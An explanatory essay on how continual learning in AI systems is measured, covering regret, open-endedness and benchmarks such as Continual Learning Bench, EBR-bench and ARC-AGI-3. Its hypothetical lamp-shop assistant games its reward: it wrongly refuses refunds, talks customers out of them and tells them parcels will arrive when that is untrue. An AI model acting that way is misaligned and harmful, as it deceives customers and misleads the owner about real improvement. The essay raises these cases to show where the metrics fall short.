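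Abel and colleagues illustrated this with a small grid world that had ten versions, each with its own walls and rewards. At every step, the world had a one-in-a-thousand chance of switching to another version, and the agent couldn't see which version it was in. They compared two forms of a standard learning algorithm. One kept adjusting its estimates by the same proportion, while the other made smaller and smaller adjustments until it settled. Over 250 runs, the one that kept adjusting earned more reward. They call this conclusion unsurprising, since no fixed strategy could stay the best for long in that world.

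Whether a problem counts as continual depends on the basis, the set of fixed strategies the assistant can switch between. Suppose the best assistant recommends reading lamps every November and garden lamps every May. If none of the strategies can take the date into account, the assistant has to keep switching between them, so it never stops learning. A single strategy that uses the date could make both recommendations, and the assistant would no longer need to switch. Abel and colleagues prove that, outside special cases, some other basis always turns a continual problem into an ordinary one. But they argue that engineers don't choose the basis freely, because memory and computing power limit what they can build.

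The owner couldn't use the definition to test her assistant, because Abel and colleagues prove that no general procedure can decide whether a given agent will ever settle. An agent can also keep learning forever without improving. An assistant that swapped pointlessly between two scripts every Monday would count as a continual learner. Someone has to choose a measure of performance to pick out the best agents, and the definition works with many measures.

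### Average reward and regret

One common choice is the average reward over the long run:

$$\lim_{k \to \infty} \frac{1}{k}\, \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_k\right]$$

This is 70 for A and 80 for B. B's ten weeks of learning don't change its average, because no finite period affects an average over an endless future. An assistant that scored 0 for ten years and 80 from then on would also average 80.

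Regret keeps track of what learning costs. It is the total shortfall against some reference score $r^*$, such as the best score anyone could have achieved:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(r^* - r_t\right)$$

If 80 is the best possible score, B builds up a regret of 200 in its first ten weeks and none after that. A's regret grows by 10 every week, so it matches B's total in week 20 and exceeds it after that. A system that learns well therefore has a regret curve that flattens out.

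*Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes* (2024) divides regret into three parts, which helps in deciding whether to keep a system that has started badly. By week 10, B has lost 200 points, and the owner can't recover them by switching to A. If B's early replies also drove customers away, the shop is in a worse position than it could have been, and A would start from the same position. Only the residual regret, the loss still to come if she keeps using B, should affect her decision. It is zero here, so she should keep B, even though A is still ahead on total score.

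This measure depends on $r^*$, the best possible score, which is often unknown in practice. We can set it at 80 in a made-up example, but the owner of a lamp shop doesn't know the best possible score for a December with a courier strike. Researchers therefore often compare a system with the best fixed policy they can identify afterwards.

### Failures that nobody can undo

A long-run average is a sensible measure if the system can recover from its mistakes. Behdin and colleagues point out that many real systems can't, because a failure may be irreversible, an operator may shut the system down, or a user may leave for good.

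Suppose one assistant gives wiring advice that leads to a lawsuit and closes the shop in its first week, while another does the same after 20 years. Neither shop earns anything afterwards, so the long-run average is zero for both and doesn't distinguish closing after a week from closing after 20 years.

It can also favour gambles that a sensible owner would refuse. Suppose a bold assistant earns £100 a day but has a 10% chance of closing the shop for good in its first month, while a cautious one earns £85 a day with no such risk. The expected long-run average is £90 a day for the bold assistant and £85 for the cautious one. But with the bold assistant, nine shops in ten would average £100 a day in the long run and the tenth would average nothing. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) describes measures of this kind as risk-neutral, but someone who owns a single shop has good reason to avoid the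 risk of losing it.

A bad enough failure can also stop a system from learning. *Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning* (2019) gives the example of a simulated robot that must suddenly move at a new speed. It reaches the speed briefly but falls over as a result, and once on the ground it gets little reward and learns little. In ordinary training, a reset would put the robot back on its feet, so the fall would ruin only one attempt.

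Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that without resets nobody can even estimate an expected total reward, since that would mean living through the same period many times. They propose to judge an agent on the situations it actually meets. At each step, they compare the reward it can expect over the next stretch with what it could expect if it changed its behaviour in some systematic way. They call the change a deviation, $\phi$, and the simplest kind is to use one fixed policy throughout. The deviation regret is the average difference:

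$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid \phi, h_t\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid h_t\right] \Big)$$

Here $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to step $t$, and $G_t$ is the discounted reward over a fixed number of later steps.

The owner could take "go back to January's assistant" as her deviation. On three Mondays, she estimates that January's assistant would score 75, 72 and 70 over the following month and that the current one would score 70, 74 and 78. Going back would therefore change the score by 5, −2 and −8, an average of about −1.7, so she has no reason to regret the training. She can make these estimates without having January's assistant answer any emails, as long as the current one varies its replies at random. If the current assistant offers a replacement in 30% of cases and January's would have done so in 60%, she counts the results of those offers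 twice when estimating how January's assistant would score.

Bowling and Elelimy accept that deviation regret can't rank two agents, because the agents' choices lead them into different situations. They suggest using it to check whether a single agent is adapting well, and concede that leaderboards may still need expected reward.

Behdin and colleagues recommend deviation regret as an alternative to average reward, but it doesn't solve the problem of irreversible failure. Once the shop has closed, every policy earns nothing, so each later week adds zero regret and the average shrinks towards zero. An assistant that ruined the shop in its first week would eventually score almost the same as one that had adapted perfectly. The owner needs a separate limit on failures she can't reverse, like the guardrails companies use in online experiments.

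### New and learnable, but for whom

All of these measures require a reward. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a kind of progress that requires only an observer. The system produces a series of artifacts, such as aircraft designs, research papers or game strategies. The observer studies them in order and tries to predict later ones. Let $L_n(k)$ be the observer's average error in predicting artifact $k$ after seeing the first $n$. The system is open-ended for that observer if the series is both novel and learnable.

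Novelty means that there is always something harder to predict further ahead. Whatever $n$ is, and whichever later artifact $k$ we pick, some artifact $j$ that comes after $k$ has

$$L_n(j) > L_n(k)$$

Learnability means that seeing more of the series helps. If the observer has seen $m$ artifacts and goes on to see $n$, every artifact $k$ still to come must become easier to predict:

$$L_n(k) < L_m(k)$$

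A television that shows random static fails the novelty criterion, because the viewer soon learns all there is to know about static. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels, it fails the learnability criterion, because the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one. AlphaGo meets both criteria for human players. During training it kept finding moves that experts did not expect, and people who studied its games got better at playing against it.

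The definition improves on plain novelty search, which can reward nonsense as long as it is new. But it still measures change that an observer can follow, which isn't the same as progress towards a goal. Suppose the lamp shop's assistant finds increasingly clever ways to talk customers out of refunds. Each month's method surprises the owner but makes sense to her in light of the earlier ones, so the assistant counts as open-ended even though it is getting worse. An order-lookup system whose error rate falls predictably from 5% to 1% is improving without being open-ended.

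Hughes and colleagues leave room for values in the choice of error measure, since the observer decides which features are useful to predict. But if the owner decided to track honest dealing, she would still have to define it. They also acknowledge that an open-ended system can miss large parts of a problem. For example, researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

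The result depends on the observer's abilities as well. To someone who knew the perfect strategy for Go, AlphaZero would never produce anything novel. An average player would find it novel at first, but would eventually stop learning from it because its style had become too strange. Novelty can also run out. The novelty of AdA, an agent that practised on billions of variants of simulated tasks, began to level off after about a month of training.

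### Subtracting a fresh start

A more practical test is to compare a system that remembers its experience with a copy that doesn't. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) does this with six series of related problems. Each series has a hidden structure that a system can't know beforehand but can discover along the way, and two or three experts in the field checked that the work was realistic.

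| Task | Problems | What experience can teach | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about a database | 40 | How the tables store prices, dates and reviews | Queries saved |
| Fix bugs in two software projects | 19 | Where things are and which tests to run | Steps saved |
| Map radio channels from scans | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | Overlap with the true map |
| Estimate survival with an invented disease | 20 | How five biased studies fit together | Improvement on the study's average |
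| Forecast a furniture retailer's sales | 12 | Growth rates and the effect of prices | Accuracy |
| Play poker against simple programs | 120 | Each opponent's habits | Profit per hand |

In the database task, a system may run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers a question. The column names are obscure abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. A system that works this out early can answer later questions with one query. After question 20, the researchers rename and reformat some of the tables, so part of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

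A high reward doesn't prove learning, because a strong model may do well from the first question. Asawa and colleagues therefore give the same problem $t$ to the same system with its memory wiped, and define the gain as

$$g_t = r_t^{\text{with memory}} - r_t^{\text{fresh}}$$

If a question is hard, it is equally hard for both copies, so the difference comes from experience. To compare tasks with different scales, they divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

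$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{\text{with memory}} - \bar{r}^{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\text{fresh}}}$$

A system that averages 0.5 without memory and 0.7 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a normalised gain of 0.2/0.5, or 40%. A system that goes from 0.80 to 0.85 has a gain of 25%. The second system is still better to use, so the benchmark also reports reward, on a scale where 0 is GPT-5.4's reward with no memory.

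These are the figures for three of the models on the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* in late November 2026, with 1 as the maximum for reward and gain:

| Model | How it keeps its experience | Reward | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 0.196 | 0.241 | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, a coding agent that condenses long histories | 0.185 | 0.241 | $39 |
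| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Its own notes | 0.132 | 0.182 | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 0.189 | 0.189 | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | 0.148 | 0.224 | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Its own notes | 0.104 | 0.156 | $14 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which maintains a playbook | 0.066 | 0.077 | $63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Its own notes | 0.003 | 0.081 | $13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | −0.076 | 0.036 | $15 |

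Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history in the model's context beats systems built to manage memory. The leaderboard's reward scores support this for Sonnet and GPT-5.4. But Mem0 had a higher gain than full history with GPT-5.4, and Gemini did better with notes than with its full history. The original results also had wide margins of error. With GPT-5.4, the reward was 20.1% (±9.1 points) with full history and 15.1% (±6.4 points) with Mem0. It is safer to conclude only that elaborate memory systems have yet to prove worth their extra cost.

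Full history also has an advantage in this benchmark that it might lose in real use, because the series are short. The longest has 120 problems, while a shop could receive that many emails in a few days, and a year of them would not fit in a model's context. None of the systems updated the model's weights, as the shop's nightly training does. All the models on the leaderboard date from April 2026 or earlier.

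Asawa and colleagues also separated two kinds of gain. Stability is the gain on the first problem after conditions change, when only older lessons can help. Plasticity is the gain on the problems that follow, when the system has fresh feedback. GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no stability, so most of its gain came from recent problems of the same kind. A shop assistant that learned this way would adapt quickly to a courier strike but might have to relearn bulb fittings afterwards.

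The owner would have trouble calculating the gain for her own assistant. She could have a fresh copy draft a reply to each email too, but she can only send one reply, so she would never see the outcome of the other. She would have to split her customers at random between the assistant and the fresh copy, as with a long-term holdout.

### Thirty rounds of one board game

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes EBR-bench, a test with a simpler design. AI systems play the opening part of *Earthborne Rangers*, a little-known card-based board game about exploring a wilderness, 10 or 30 times in a row. They get the rulebook, a list of the cards and a map, and can take notes between games. Only the last 20% of the games count towards the score, and the systems are told this. Early mistakes don't lower the score, so a system has good reason to experiment.

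Epoch AI found very little evidence that the models improved over either 10 or 30 games. Newer models scored somewhat higher than models from a year earlier, but this was because they started higher. An experienced human player completed 20 of the 21 objectives, far more than any of the models.

Two features of the models' play may explain why practice didn't help. The first is how much damage they took. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to damage and gets about 15 rounds a day. A random player loses 3.5 and gets about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 and got about eight. The models also experimented little. Players can choose from 32 basic types of deck, and the strongest may score twice as much as the weakest, yet models used their most common type in at least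 half of their practice games. In some runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended games 21 to 24 as fast as it could to reach the ones that counted.

Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide by an experienced player, which added between 2 and 3.5 objectives. Epoch AI has since written a more specific guide, with step-by-step instructions, and reports a larger improvement. The first result suggested that the models could hardly use good advice, but the second makes it more likely that their main weakness was in working out the lessons for themselves.

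EBR-bench covers a single game, and the human score comes from one person's memory of one recent game. Epoch AI also says that a better set-up might improve the models' performance, although a few informal trials with coding tools made no significant difference.

The two benchmarks' results are more consistent than they seem. In Continual Learning Bench, the leading system learned most clearly in the sales and radio tasks and also benefited from memory in the database task. In those tasks, it could write down a fact or save a piece of code and reuse it. It gained very little in poker, where it had to use what it noticed about an opponent to play better. EBR-bench requires much the same ability. Current systems may be better at accumulating facts than at acquiring skills. The bug-fixing task is a partial exception, because knowing where things are in the code should have helped but barely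 did.

### Learning with as few actions as possible

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures how much experience a system needs to learn a new game. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation built each game to be unlike existing ones and gives players no instructions. Players see a grid of coloured cells and a few controls, and must work out the rules and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine lessons from earlier ones.

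The measure is action efficiency, meaning the number of moves a player needs to solve a game on first meeting it. Thinking is free, and only moves that affect the game count. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats this as equivalent to learning efficiency. For each level, the foundation compares the system's moves, $a$, with the moves of a typical person who completed it, $h$. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that the penalty for extra moves is quadratic, so the score for a slow system falls in proportion to

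$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If a person needs 20 moves, a system that needs 40 gets a quarter of the credit, and one that needs 60 gets a ninth. This discourages trying everything until something works. The same reasoning applies to the shop owner's assistant, because its experiments use up customers.

Unlike gain, the measure doesn't compare a system with a fresh copy of itself, so the system could use few moves either because it learns fast or because it already knows similar games. The foundation tries to prevent the second case by keeping its official test games private and making them different from the public ones.

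In March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the new model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes mostly from the harness, the software that connects the model to the benchmark's games.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
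| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a large effect from the same two features with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

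The improvement therefore belongs to the whole system, including whatever carries its memory. In Continual Learning Bench, Sonnet also did worse when it had to rely on its own notes, though by much less. Astra's 62.7% is the relevant score for comparing models from different companies, because every model can run on the Standard harness. The 99.9% is relevant to someone who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's own features. Mixing the two is a common mistake. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol that came from the Standard harness.

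With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that a leading model that understands a game's rules generally plays it about as efficiently as a person, though it had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even once they could solve the games.

This is strong evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar small game quickly. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and that they lack the complexity of the real world. The models in Epoch AI's report are all older than Astra, so its results don't show how Astra would do with a longer game such as *Earthborne Rangers*.

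### What profit leaves out

Running a business is an open-ended test with an obvious score, but a rise in that score can have causes other than experience. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a vending machine for simulated months. The model orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and its score is the money it ends up with. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. The shop lost money at first, partly because employees talked the model into giving discounts. It did better later in the year, but by then it had newer models and better tools, so nobody can attribute the improvement to experience alone.

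Profit is a good measure of learning in the poker task of Continual Learning Bench. Both players start every hand with the same number of chips, the opponents follow fixed rules, and the researchers can deal the same cards to a copy of the system without memory. They also estimated that an expert who knew the opponents' rules would win at most 9.49 times the standard opening bet per hand. Profit is a worse measure of learning in a real shop, because nobody can rerun the same month without the system's memory or know the most the shop could have earned.

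Suppose the lamp shop makes £3,000 in March and £3,600 in June. If £200 of the increase came from customers of a rival that closed, and £400 from refunds that the assistant wrongly refused, the assistant hasn't improved. The monthly accounts would look the same if it had learned to sell better lamps. The customers who were refused refunds lose that £400, and the shop will see the effect only later, if they stop buying.

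Profit also doesn't show how much risk the shop took. An assistant that recommended untested wiring kits might earn more than a careful one in 11 months out of 12. It would probably rank higher in a test lasting a few months, and any system that learned from monthly profit would have an incentive to do the same.

### Learning towards a chosen reward

In all of these tests, people chose the objective before the system began. Asawa and colleagues decided that fewer queries were better, the game's publisher and Epoch AI defined the objectives of *Earthborne Rangers*, and Andon Labs measured success in money. ARC-AGI-3 hides the goal from the player, but a designer still chose it in advance.

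These choices are reasonable for a test of learning, because researchers need to trust a score before they can tell whether it is rising. But a high gain only means that a system gets better at earning the reward it is given. If the lamp shop uses thumbs up as the reward, an assistant with a higher gain will learn sooner that customers like to hear their parcel is coming on Monday, whether or not that is true. Whether this counts as improvement depends on the owner's objective, which a test of learning can't determine.
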